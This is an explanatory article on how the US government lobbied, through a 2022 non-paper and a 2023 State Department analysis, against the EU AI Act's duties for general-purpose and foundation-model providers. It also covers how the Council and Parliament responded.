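# US government lobbying against the EU AI Act's foundation-model rules, 2022–2023

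## What rules was the EU writing, and why did Washington care?

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. Negotiators reached political agreement on it in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. The US government sent the Europeans comments several times during the drafting. Two sets of private comments became public through the press, and in both the US asked for lighter duties on companies that build general-purpose AI, meaning AI with many different uses. The first, a paper from October 2022, is now available in full. The second, a State Department analysis that Bloomberg reported in October 2023, is known publicly only through press accounts.

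### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes laws. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states' governments, then each work out their own amendments. A law passes only if both approve the same text. Member states take six-month turns chairing the Council, and the country in the chair (the Presidency) writes the compromise drafts, which is why people referred to a "French" text and a "Czech" text in 2022.

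Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences in trilogues, closed negotiations between representatives of the two bodies and the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) says they began as an informal practice in the early 1990s and that the institutions wrote rules for them only later. According to The Parliament Magazine, Parliament sends the chair or a vice-chair of the responsible committee, the rapporteur (the member who steers the bill) and the rapporteur's counterparts from other political groups. The Presidency negotiates for the Council, and the Commission acts as a mediator of sorts. Parliament and the Council must then formally approve any agreement.

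A foreign government has no formal role in this process and can only talk to the people who do. One customary way is to circulate a non-paper, an unofficial document that states a government's views without a formal commitment. The US comments of October 2022 were a non-paper.

### Duties that follow the use

The Commission modelled its 2021 proposal on EU product-safety law and sorted AI by risk. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes four levels: a ban on a few applications, heavy requirements for high-risk ones, some transparency duties for limited-risk ones, and no specific duties for the rest. Systems are high-risk if they are used in certain areas, such as hiring or policing. A system's level depends mainly on what its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market, intends it to be used for.

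Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, explain where this idea of an "intended purpose" comes from using geotextiles, permeable fabrics that builders lay in the ground to reinforce or drain it. Manufacturers must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. The same logic works fairly well for narrow software. If a program exists only to sort job applications, its maker need only test whether it treats protected groups fairly.

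Suppose an American company trains a language model on text from across the web. The model can translate, draft emails and write code, and the company sells access to it without specifying a purpose. A year later, a small firm in Lyon trains it further on its own data (fine-tuning), turns it into a tool that ranks CVs, and sells the tool to employers. Hiring is a high-risk area, so somebody must show that the designers managed risks from the start, that the training data suit the applicants the tool will judge, and that the tool is accurate enough for the task. The firm in Lyon knows the purpose but never saw the American company's training data, and the American company made most of the relevant choices before the hiring tool existed.

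According to Boine and Rolnick, the rules assume that a system's purpose is decided before the system is built, but a foundation model is built first and its uses are decided later. Its developer cannot comply in advance with requirements that differ for each of a practically unlimited number of uses, and those who deploy it can rarely fix the problem afterwards. Boine and Rolnick expected that schools, local authorities and small companies would ignore the rules, avoid using such models in sensitive areas, or have to get access to the training data and retrain the model, which few could afford.

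Under the Commission's wording, the whole burden would have fallen on the party in Lyon. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, pointed out in a policy brief that anyone who adapted or fine-tuned a general-purpose model "would have to shoulder all responsibilities of the provider". This seems to have been more an oversight than a considered choice. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-3 ten months before the Commission published its proposal, but the proposal did not mention general-purpose AI, as the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU noted in its *AI Act updated position* (2022).

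Few people disputed that a hiring tool should be safe, but they disagreed about whether the provider of the model or the downstream company that builds on or uses it should be responsible for that. Assigning responsibility was difficult because only the provider knows how it built the model and only the downstream company knows what the model is for. Whoever carries the duties also pays for the testing and paperwork and risks the fines. The Council's November 2021 draft exempted general-purpose AI as such, but by the autumn of 2022 the Council was preparing to put some high-risk duties on providers. The US objected to this plan in its non-paper.

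### What Parliament added in June 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted its position. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Parliament had not yet adopted its own version, so its members still had time to react. They adopted it on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file.

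Their text contained a new Article 28b for providers of foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition: a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. With this article Parliament departed from the logic of 2021, because the duties attached to the model whatever anyone later did with it. A provider had to meet them before putting the model on the market, and it made no difference whether the company sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. The adopted text of the European Parliament contains these duties:

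| Article 28b | What the provider had to do | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Show that it had identified, reduced and mitigated risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not mitigate | Only "reasonably foreseeable" risks; independent experts are an example of a suitable method |
| 2(b) | Use only datasets under proper data governance, which includes examining the sources and possible biases | The measures had to be "appropriate" |
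| 2(c) | Achieve appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life | Evaluation with independent experts is again an example |
| 2(d) | Reduce energy use and waste, and make it possible to measure and log consumption | No duty to reduce until technical standards were out |
| 2(e) and 3 | Write technical documentation and instructions that let downstream companies comply, and keep the documentation for ten years | None |
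| 2(f) | Run a quality management system | Providers could experiment with how they did this |
| 2(g) | Register the model in an EU database | None |
| 4 | For generative models: meet transparency duties, build in safeguards against unlawful content, and publish a summary of the use of copyrighted training data | The summary had to be "sufficiently detailed"; there was no duty to list every work |

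Parliament did not propose compulsory outside audits. Both mentions of independent experts follow the words "such as", so a company could have argued that its own testing was an appropriate method too. The energy clause is unclear about timing. The sentence postponing the duty comes before the one on measuring and logging, so a lawyer could read the logging requirement as applying at once or, like the rest of the clause, only once the standards were in place.

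According to Boine and Rolnick, the registration entry had to include the sources of the training data, the computing power and training time, the model's results on benchmarks and in internal and external tests, its foreseeable risks, and an explanation of why the provider could not mitigate the risks that remained. Companies commonly treat several of these items as trade secrets.

Parliament also kept duties on the downstream company. Under the amended Article 28, a company that substantially modified a general-purpose system and so made it high-risk became the provider of the new system, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider had to give that company documentation, information about the system's capabilities, and technical access or other help. Parliament extended this rule to foundation models integrated directly into high-risk systems and added protection for trade secrets.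 In the example, the firm in Lyon would be responsible for the hiring tool, while the American company would be responsible for the model and would have to help the firm comply.

It is hard to judge how burdensome these requirements would have been. The law firm Fieldfisher wrote in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that, under the May 2023 draft, the providers of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM 2 would probably have had to withdraw them from the market immediately. Boine and Rolnick also thought parts of the article were unachievable, since nobody knew how to make such a model predictable. But Parliament asked only for "appropriate" levels and said compliance should take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A lenient regulator could have interpreted those words generously, and Fieldfisher's forecast is near the harsh end of the plausible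 readings.

### Washington's stake

Boine and Rolnick's examples of foundation models are PaLM, Claude, BERT, Llama, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and GPT-4. American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) made all of these except Stable Diffusion, which is associated with London-based Stability AI. Duties on foundation-model providers would therefore have fallen mostly on American firms, though Parliament singled out no country, while duties on downstream companies would have fallen on anyone building products for the European market, including many European businesses. The legal question of who carries the duties thus affected how they would be divided between American and European firms, though only roughly, because American firms build applications too.

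American providers also could not avoid the law by staying outside the EU. Peters (2023), in *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version of the Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, notes that the duties covered systems used in the EU or producing effects there, wherever the company was based. US officials disliked this breadth and complained in their non-paper that the Council had left "output" and "used in the Union" undefined. Gstrein and colleagues write that many on the European side hoped for another "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become the standard elsewhere, as happened with data protection.

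The US and EU had also set up the Trade and Technology Council in 2021 as a forum for their ministers to discuss trade and technology policy. One of its aims was to keep their approaches to AI compatible. *US and Europe Look Set to Clash Over Artificial Intelligence*, from the think tank CEPA, described AI as a potential pillar of transatlantic cooperation on technology and discussed the US paper in the context of the ministers' next meeting, due on 5 December 2022. That meeting fell one day before the Council of the EU adopted its position on the Act. The forum gave American officials regular opportunities to raise the draft law but no vote on it. Its joint statements were non-binding, as the Commission indicated when it submitted a draft of one to the Council of the EU (2022).

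Critics and the press call what the US did "lobbying", while the US government described it in terms of cooperation. In its non-paper of October 2022, the government praised the EU's "thoughtful architecture", attributed many of its comments to growing cooperation under the Trade and Technology Council, and hoped for "further constructive dialogue". Euractiv obtained the non-paper, and its article *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* said the United States was "pushing for" changes, including a broader exemption for general-purpose AI. The article also said the non-paper repeated many of the ideas and much of the wording of feedback that the US had sent to EU lawmakers in March 2022. Governments routinely comment on each other's draft laws, and calling a request to relieve providers of a duty "lobbying" or "cooperation" doesn't change its content.

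The main dates run as follows:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 29 November 2021: a Council draft exempts general-purpose AI as such.
- March 2022: the US sends EU lawmakers its initial feedback.
- May 2022: the French Presidency drops the exemption and proposes duties for providers.
- October 2022: the US circulates its non-paper on the Czech Presidency's draft.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
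- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its position.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position, with Article 28b, and the trilogues begin.
- October 2023: Bloomberg reports the State Department's analysis, aimed mostly at Parliament's text.
- 8 December 2023: the negotiators reach political agreement.

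## What did the October 2022 non-paper ask for, and did the Council agree?

The U.S. Government's *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions* concerns the Czech Presidency's draft for the Council. It predates Parliament's Article 28b and does not use the term "foundation model". According to Euractiv, Washington sent it to selected officials in some EU capitals and to the Commission. Sending it to the capitals made sense because the member states' governments were about to settle the Council's position.

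The non-paper often reused wording from the US feedback of March 2022. That feedback came before the French proposal of May 2022 to put duties on providers, so nothing in it about general-purpose AI was a comment on those duties.

### Articles 4a to 4c

The French Council presidency handed three draft articles on general-purpose AI to the Czech presidency. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contains the Czech version of 23 September.

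Article 4a limited the duties specific to high-risk AI to those in Article 4b, and these duties applied whether or not a downstream company would fine-tune the model.

Article 4b covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as part of one. Such a system had to meet the requirements for high-risk AI, including risk management, data governance, documentation and accuracy. The provider had to assess its own compliance, monitor the system after release and give other providers the information they needed to comply. Article 4b(6) replaced the requirements' references to an intended purpose with the system's possible high-risk uses.

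Article 4c exempted a provider from the duties in Article 4b if it explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. A provider that learned of misuse had to act. The American company in the earlier example could have avoided the duties by forbidding high-risk uses, but the firm in Lyon would then have broken the company's terms by building its hiring tool.

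The Czechs made an important change to Article 4b in this draft. Earlier versions applied some of the high-risk requirements directly to providers of general-purpose AI. The new version referred to the whole chapter of requirements, which on paper added record-keeping and human oversight. But none of the chapter would apply to these providers until the Commission adopted an implementing act, a detailed follow-up rule that needs the member states' involvement. The Commission would have 18 months from the Act's entry into force to write it, and would have to adapt the requirements to what was technically feasible for general-purpose AI.

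### What Washington wanted changed

General-purpose AI takes up only four paragraphs of the non-paper. The US government first recommended separating the responsibilities and liability of the "original manufacturer" from those of the "users" (downstream companies) who turn its system into high-risk AI. It objected that the draft placed duties on any provider whose system might be put to a high-risk use, without considering how much control the provider had over that use.

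The US government then "strongly" urged the Council to reconsider how Articles 4a and 4b allocated responsibilities. It argued that applying the risk-management duties to all providers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible", because a provider may know little about how or in what context its system will later be used. The government did not list any duties that providers should keep, so it is unclear whether it would have accepted a shorter list or wanted something close to an exemption.

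The last request concerned trade secrets. The US wanted the Council to delete Articles 4b(5) and 4c to the extent that they forced providers to disclose confidential information or let others use it. If the Council did not intend the articles to do this, the US asked it to say so, and it wanted any disclosure to be compensated. Euractiv described this as opposition to any requirement that providers cooperate with downstream companies, which goes somewhat further than the non-paper's conditional wording.

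The request is odd given the draft text. Article 4b(5) required cooperation to "preserve, as appropriate" the trade secrets that worried the US, though "as appropriate" is vague enough to justify asking for clarification. Article 4c contained nothing about disclosure, and deleting it would have removed the providers' exemption, which the US is very unlikely to have intended.

### Who can see what

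Article 4b(6) supports the central US argument that a provider cannot manage risks it cannot see. A provider would have had to consider the risks of using its model in hiring, policing, border control and the other areas on the Act's list without knowing which customers would use it in which area. The Council's text also required testing against thresholds suited to the purpose, and an error rate that is tolerable in one area may be unacceptable in another.

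Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues (2023) argued for keeping duties on developers in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that helped lead the policy brief, reported more than 50 signatories. Kak and colleagues concede that anyone may find it difficult to imagine every use of a model and rate its risk. But the original developer can examine the training data and find gaps in its own evaluations, while downstream companies usually cannot. Whatever its use, a model may also produce hate speech or reproduce phone numbers and medical documents from its training data, and in their view only changes to the model itself can address these harms.

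These arguments are compatible because they concern different duties. If a provider doesn't know how its model will be used, that is a good reason not to make it certify somebody else's hiring tool. The provider can still reasonably be expected to examine its data, document its design choices and test whether the model leaks personal information. The US applied its argument to risk management, where it is strongest, but the word "impossible" seems too strong for the text the Council eventually adopted. Article 9 of that text limited risk management to risks that a provider could reasonably reduce through development, design or adequate technical information.

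A company that offers its model through its own online service can set conditions and look for abuse, while one that publishes the model for download can see little of how it is used. The US remark about each provider's level of control fits this difference. The US request on trade secrets fits less well with the rest of its case, because downstream companies can only take on more of the responsibility if they know enough about the model, and Article 4b(5) was the clause that obliged providers to inform them.

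### The rest of the paper

Most of the non-paper is about other matters. The US wanted a narrower definition of AI that left out "hand-crafted rules-based systems". It preferred to judge each system's risk individually, based on its threats, its vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and size of possible harm. It also suggested an appeals process for companies that thought the EU had wrongly classed their systems as high-risk.

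The draft allowed authorities to inspect the source code of a high-risk system when this was "necessary" to check compliance. The US asked who would decide what was necessary, and wanted the code's owner to take part in the deliberations. It wanted European bodies to be free to use technical standards developed in the United States. It also sought a role for "like-minded international partners" in at least a subgroup of the AI Board, the planned body of national regulators.

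The draft exempted foreign authorities that used AI in law enforcement cooperation under international agreements. US officials considered this too narrow because it left out border management and much police work done without a formal agreement. They came closest to a threat when they warned that, if the exemption stayed as it was, many US agencies "will likely stop sharing" rather than risk exposing their methods.

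### Similar words from industry

On 27 September 2022, BSA, a trade association of software companies, and nine other associations called on the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI (BSA, 2022). They said the proposals would impose "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI", harm open-source development and slow the adoption of AI. They also asked for a balanced allocation of responsibilities along the value chain, the series of companies between the original developer and the final user. Morrison (2022), in *EU AI Act Should 'Exclude General Purpose Artificial Intelligence'*, reported that BSA wanted a clearer division of responsibilities between developers and deployers.

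Google had used similar language in July. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes a paper in which the company told the Commission that several of the high-risk requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems. Microsoft wrote to the Czech Presidency that nobody could comply with any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose.

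The resemblance to the non-paper is obvious, but it does not establish who influenced whom. American officials may have borrowed the argument from companies, companies may have heard it from officials, or both may have reached it independently, which would not have been hard given how the draft worked. The US had already used much of the non-paper's wording in its March feedback, months before Google's paper and the joint statement, which complicates any simple account of influence. The demands also differed, as the associations wanted the general-purpose AI provisions removed, while the US asked for duties to be allocated differently. Much of the US paper covered matters such as border management, which would be of little interest to a software company.

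### What the Council adopted

The member states' ambassadors unanimously approved the final Czech text on 18 November, and the Council of the EU adopted its position on 6 December. The table compares the main US requests with the Council's text and dates the relevant wording where the drafts allow it.

| US request | Council's position | Origin of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Separate the provider's responsibilities from those of downstream companies | Providers kept duties of their own; the Commission had to consider the "specificities of the AI value chain" when adapting them | The phrase on the value chain was new on 19 October |
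| Reconsider risk-management duties for all providers | The duties stayed in principle, but took effect only with the Commission's act | Draft of 23 September |
| Delete or clarify Articles 4b(5) and 4c; compensate disclosure | Both articles stayed, with the same protection for trade secrets and no compensation | Draft of 23 September |
| Narrow the definition of AI | It still included "logic- and knowledge based approaches" | An explanatory recital of 23 September already left out systems that only follow human-written rules |
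| Assess each system individually and allow appeals | The list of high-risk uses stayed, with an exception for systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision; the articles on classification provided no appeal | The US had welcomed the "purely accessory" test in its non-paper |
| Widen the exemption for foreign authorities | It still required an international agreement on law enforcement and judicial cooperation | No concession |
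| Drop or define "digital sovereignty" as an aim of standards | The Czechs replaced it with "open strategic autonomy" | Draft of 23 September |
| Ensure that labels on deep fakes do not restrict artistic freedom | The labelling duty must not impede evidently creative or fictional works | Recital of 23 September, strengthened on 19 October |

The Czech presidency may have used the non-paper, but it did not copy the suggestions line by line. In a footnote, the US pointed out that a clause on police use of live biometric identification referred, read literally, to "the critical infrastructure of natural persons", and offered a correction. The Council kept the faulty sentence. It also kept "specific" in the same clause, where the US wanted "credible".

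The deferral to the Commission is the change that looks most like a concession, but it predates the non-paper. The draft containing it is dated 23 September, and Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) described it that day. Euractiv dates the non-paper to October and contrasts the US warning with the deferral, which the Czechs had already proposed.

Schyns, however, dates the non-paper to September, and some of its wording suggests that US officials drafted it early or worked from an old text. They asked the Czech Presidency to reconsider Articles 4a and 4b "when modifying" them in the second part of the third draft, issued on 23 September. They also objected to "digital sovereignty", which that part had removed. But they were commenting on the first part of the same draft, which Euractiv saw on 16 September, so even an early version of the non-paper could have preceded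 the deferral by only about a week. The Presidency attributed its changes to comments that the member states had to submit by 2 September.

The non-paper is therefore very unlikely to have caused the deferral. Earlier American influence is still possible, through the March feedback or conversations that left no public record, and member states may have repeated American or corporate arguments in their own comments.

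The later changes were smaller and did not all favour providers. The Council's draft of 19 October added the reference to the value chain, which echoes the US concern about control. The non-paper is dated only by month, so it may have arrived before or after that draft. By 25 November the Czechs had also postponed the providers' procedural duties, such as self-assessment and monitoring, until the Commission's act applied. But the October draft made providers liable to fines for breaking the general-purpose AI rules, a penalty the previous draft had omitted by mistake.

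### The "last-ditch push"

Schyns wrote her report for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. The report's introduction lists "a last-ditch push by the US Government" among the ways technology companies weakened the Act. The group said on its website that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results".

The documents the group obtained through freedom-of-information requests are good evidence of corporate lobbying. They include Google's paper and minutes of a July 2021 meeting at which Microsoft and a senior Commission official discussed the EU and US positions on the draft. They show much less about the US government's effect on the Council. Schyns quotes the non-paper and notes that it closely matched the companies' priorities, but she cites no document showing that a member state or the Presidency changed the text because of it.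 She acknowledges that the Council's secrecy makes it hard to establish how the lobbying worked, and writes that it "certainly appears" to have succeeded.

Her own evidence also suggests another explanation, that the Council may have left the details to the Commission because governments disagreed. Council minutes from 17 May 2022 show that some governments already thought general-purpose AI should "not be covered by the regulation", while others welcomed the French proposal. Deferring the details is a common way to settle such a disagreement, and it would have appealed to a Presidency that wanted a deal by December.

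Schyns called the postponement a win for Big Tech, but industry groups did not treat it as one. BusinessEurope, a confederation of employers' organisations, objected before the vote that broad regulation of general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, complained in *AI Act & startups* (2022) that the final Czech text still subjected all general-purpose AI to most of the Act's requirements. Lobbyists have reason to sound dissatisfied while negotiations continue, but on this point they described the text fairly. The Council had postponed deciding what the duties would contain, but it had kept them on the provider.

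## What did the 2023 State Department analysis claim, and how did EU officials answer?

By May 2023 American officials disagreed about the EU's plans. Some in the White House and the Commerce Department supported the strong measures the EU was considering for products such as ChatGPT, according to a Bloomberg story excerpted in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT's Riskiness Splits Biden Administration on EU's AI Rules*. National security officials and some people at the State Department thought aggressive regulation would put the United States at a competitive disadvantage. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people involved in the discussions, concluded that the US had no coherent response to the EU. A National Security Council spokesman said only that the administration was working on a "cohesive and comprehensive approach".

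The document that leaked that autumn came from the State Department, which Bloomberg had identified as a source of some of the opposition. Bloomberg did not report whether Commerce or the White House had approved the document.

### The meeting in Luleå

The ministers of the Trade and Technology Council met in Luleå, Sweden, on 31 May 2023, two weeks before Parliament's vote. The White House (2023) listed Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo among the American co-chairs. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, was a European co-chair, and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, also took part.

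Bloomberg reported in October that Blinken had objected to several of Parliament's proposals on generative AI during a meeting with Commission officials in Sweden. It did not report which ones, or how the officials replied. Breton met Blinken on 31 May and stressed the need for "global rules" on AI, according to Agence Europe's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council, Thierry Breton stresses importance of global rules* (2023). He may have been answering Blinken's objections, but none appear in the news item. The Commission could not have withdrawn Parliament's amendments.

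In public the two sides emphasised what they shared. Their joint statement reaffirmed a "risk-based approach", as IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted. They also promised a draft code of conduct on AI within weeks, as Bermingham reported in *US and EU officials developing guidelines for AI and other new tech*. The code was a European idea and would be voluntary, unlike the AI Act, which would bind companies by law. In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed the Politico journalist Mark Scott, who had been in Luleå. Scott said that Vestager handed Raimondo a two-page note about the code over lunch. He also said it was "putting it very mildly" to say, as Hendrix had, that the US and EU did not see eye to eye on how to handle AI.

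### What Bloomberg reported in October

Bloomberg reported on the State Department's analysis on 6 October 2023. The full story is available in the Borneo Bulletin as *EU's AI policy will only benefit 'Big Tech', US warns*. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the department had shared the analysis with European counterparts "in recent weeks", along with line-by-line edits of certain provisions. One of them said the US had offered the comments in a spirit of cooperation. Bloomberg called the analysis Washington's most detailed position on the law.

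Only press accounts of the analysis are public, so it helps to separate the wording that Bloomberg quoted from what its reporters paraphrased:

| Claim in the 2023 analysis | What Bloomberg printed |
|---|---|
| Some of Parliament's rules rest on unclear terms | Quotation: "vague or undefined" |
| The law should address the risks of how people use models, not how companies develop them | Paraphrase |
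| Compliance costs would favour companies with the resources to pay them and hurt smaller ones | Paraphrase |
| Europe would gain less productivity from AI | Quotation: "dampening the expected boost to productivity" |
| Jobs and investment could move elsewhere | Quotation: "potentially leading to a migration of jobs and investment" |
| Companies would invest less in developing and selling AI in the EU | Quotation: "limiting the competitiveness of European firms" |

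The best-known claim, about small firms, is therefore a paraphrase. The Borneo Bulletin's headline, that the law would "only" benefit Big Tech, is stronger than anything in the story.

The complaint about vague terms has independent support. Bloomberg did not list the terms, but Article 28b, Parliament's set of duties for foundation-model providers, relied heavily on words such as "appropriate". Four Stanford University researchers who tried to grade companies against the article wrote that the draft did not make precise how to interpret or enforce its duties, so they had to devise their own grading scales (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023, *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*). They wanted the EU to specify the duties more closely, for instance by settling which aspects of a model's performance a provider had to describe, which it could do while keeping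 all of the duties.

The preference for regulating uses repeats the argument of the 2022 non-paper, but it works less well against Parliament's text, which mostly covered matters that a provider controls, such as its training data, tests and documentation. Some American criticism of the EU also weighed against regulating only uses. In Roll Call's *Europe's approach to regulate AI seen as too hasty for US* (2023), Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that AI's future "is not going to be application-specific". A law that covers only applications would fit general-purpose systems badly, which was one of the reasons for writing rules about the models themselves.

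The economic forecasts are harder to assess, because Bloomberg quoted no estimate of how much productivity or investment Europe would lose. It reported only the reasoning that training large language models already takes a lot of resources. European executives had made a similar argument in June, in an open letter warning that the draft would jeopardise "Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty", according to TNW's *EU's AI Act will hurt smaller companies, US warns* (2023).

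One weakness in the claim about migration is that the duties applied to any model offered in the EU, so a developer that moved from Paris to Boston would escape them only by giving up its European customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say in 2023 that his company would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply, but he later took this back. Regulation is also only one influence on where companies invest. The German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All* lists others, including research funding, taxes, patents and access to finance.

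### "Sufficiently" independent experts

One specific American edit is public, through a different press report. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* summarises a Politico story that the US sent European policymakers a non-paper with "suggested edits" in August 2023. In one edit, the US recommended that the experts who check foundation models "need only be 'sufficiently' independent", and not necessarily fully so.

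Article 28b mentioned independent experts only as an example, which the edit would have loosened. A provider could more easily have argued that an auditing firm it paid, or a separate team of its own, was independent enough to test the model. There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, since Bommasani and colleagues found that standards for evaluating foundation models were unfinished and that the field lacked an established body of auditors. But "sufficiently" is undefined, which makes it an odd word for the US government to propose while criticising the law as vague.

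Microsoft went further in a September 2023 paper for the member states, which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through a freedom-of-information request to the Swedish government. The company asked negotiators to "remov[e] references to independent experts". It also wanted to exempt foundation models that a company does not place on the market. But it welcomed Parliament's approach as "more targeted" than the Council's.

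Both requests would have weakened the role of outside experts, but the American one would have kept them in the text. Parliament had not made outside verification compulsory, so Corporate Europe Observatory overstates the case when it presents the edit as support for Big Tech's wish to end independent verification.

Politico's August non-paper and Bloomberg's documents may be the same. Both accounts describe suggested wording changes, and someone speaking in early October could have called late August "recent weeks". But the State Department may equally have sent an early set of edits and then a longer analysis. No available source shows which is true, so it is safest not to treat the edit about experts as part of the 2023 analysis.

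### Who counts as a small firm?

The claim about small firms rests on sound arithmetic. Suppose that documenting a model, registering it and running a quality management system costs any developer €2 million a year (all the figures in this example and the next are invented). Compliance would add 10 per cent to the spending of a start-up that puts €20 million a year into its model, but only 0.1 per cent to that of a company that puts in €2 billion. Big developers would probably have more data to examine and more tests to run, but even if the large company paid ten times as much as the start-up, compliance would add only 1 per cent to its spending.

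Compliance staff are also a fixed cost. The French start-up Mistral AI had eighteen people in the autumn of 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Hiring three compliance officers would have increased its headcount by a sixth.

Few small firms train foundation models, however, because training is expensive, as the State Department said. Mistral had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding, and Germany's Aleph Alpha raised $500 million. In October 2023 the negotiators were discussing a separate tier for "very capable" models, a narrower group than Article 28b covered. The Future Society, a non-profit, counted about ten providers in it, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Article 28b did not exempt open-source models, so it would also have applied to some developers with much less money. The State Department had a point about these few small developers.

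Far more small firms use somebody else's model than build their own, and their interests differ. Suppose that 500 firms like the one in Lyon build on the same American model. If the provider tests and documents it once, for €2 million, all of them can use the results. If each firm instead has to spend €20,000 finding out what it can, they spend €10 million in total and still cannot examine the training data. Lighter duties for the provider would then raise costs for small companies.

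This second calculation also has limits. The provider can raise its prices to recover the €2 million, or keep the model out of Europe. Also, not every duty in Article 28b would have saved the firm in Lyon work. The firm needs to know how the model was tested, but it gains little from a record of how much electricity the training used.

Lawmakers can also protect small developers without relieving large ones by setting a threshold. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more disclosure about how people use foundation models, but suggested requiring it only of the most influential providers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does with very large online platforms. Bloomberg reported no American proposal of this kind. If the worry was mainly about small firms, an exemption for them would have been the obvious request, whereas a general shift from regulating development to regulating use would have helped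 Google and OpenAI as well.

American critics of the finished law have instead emphasized its costs to American firms. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an article for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that American firms bear a disproportionate share of the costs because they supply most of the models. She cites a count of 40 American foundation models against 3 European ones, and objects that the EU bases maximum fines on a company's worldwide revenue. Her argument does not contradict the State Department's, because large American companies can pay most of the total while small European ones pay more relative to their size. Nor is it evidence of the department's motives three years earlier. But the US was addressing Europeans in 2023, so it makes sense that it emphasized harm to European firms.

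### Could providers have complied?

Bommasani and colleagues published their study on 15 June 2023, the day after Parliament's vote. They found 22 requirements for foundation-model providers in Parliament's text and picked the 12 they could judge from public information: three on data, two on computing resources, four on the model itself and three on its deployment. They graded ten providers on their flagship models, giving each 0 to 4 points per requirement, for a maximum of 48. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and reached substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The whole team then settled the differences.

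No provider came close to full marks. Tech Brew (2023) reported that BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience project, scored highest with 36 points. Google's PaLM 2 received 27, OpenAI's GPT-4 25 and Meta's LLaMA 21. Anthropic's Claude, AI21 Labs' Jurassic-2 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous each scored below 10, according to Techzine's *Research*. Most providers did badly on copyright, energy use, risk mitigation and evaluation. The draft required providers to explain why they could not mitigate the risks that remained, and none of the ten did.

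The scores do not track company size. EleutherAI, which releases its models openly, got 19 of the 20 points for data and computing, where Google and OpenAI disclosed little. Google got 11 of the 12 points for deployment, because a company that keeps control of its model can more easily monitor how people use it. Low scores often seem to reflect a choice about what to publish. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI withheld details of the training data and computing power, citing competition and safety.

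Bommasani and colleagues concluded that providers could feasibly meet the 12 requirements. They added up the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each one and got 42 points out of 48, so one or the other was already doing most of what Parliament asked. This shows each practice was possible, but it is weaker evidence that a single provider could combine them, because open release makes deployment harder to monitor. The study left out some of the most demanding requirements, and the researchers warned in a footnote that their scores understate the difficulty of meeting all 22. It did not measure costs, so it doesn't resolve the dispute about small firms.

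Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) reports that the researchers, too, "extensively engaged with EU legislators" in the following months. Still, their published grades and reasons are easier to check than the State Department's forecasts. They make it hard to argue that the draft as a whole was impossible to comply with, though Bloomberg did not attribute that claim to the department.

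### How EU officials answered

The Commission and the State Department both declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the documents. No public reply to them has come to light from Breton or Vestager, or from Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members who led Parliament's work on the law. They may well have answered privately, since the US had sent its comments that way.

Tudorache did defend the law in general terms during the negotiations. He told Roll Call, in an article of 6 September 2023, that the EU had started work on AI because self-regulation by companies was "no longer sufficient". Later that month he visited Washington, where he met members of Congress and officials from the White House and the State Department, and gave an interview to Axios. The visit came before Bloomberg's story but after the August non-paper, so he may already have known what the Americans wanted,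 though Axios did not ask him about it.

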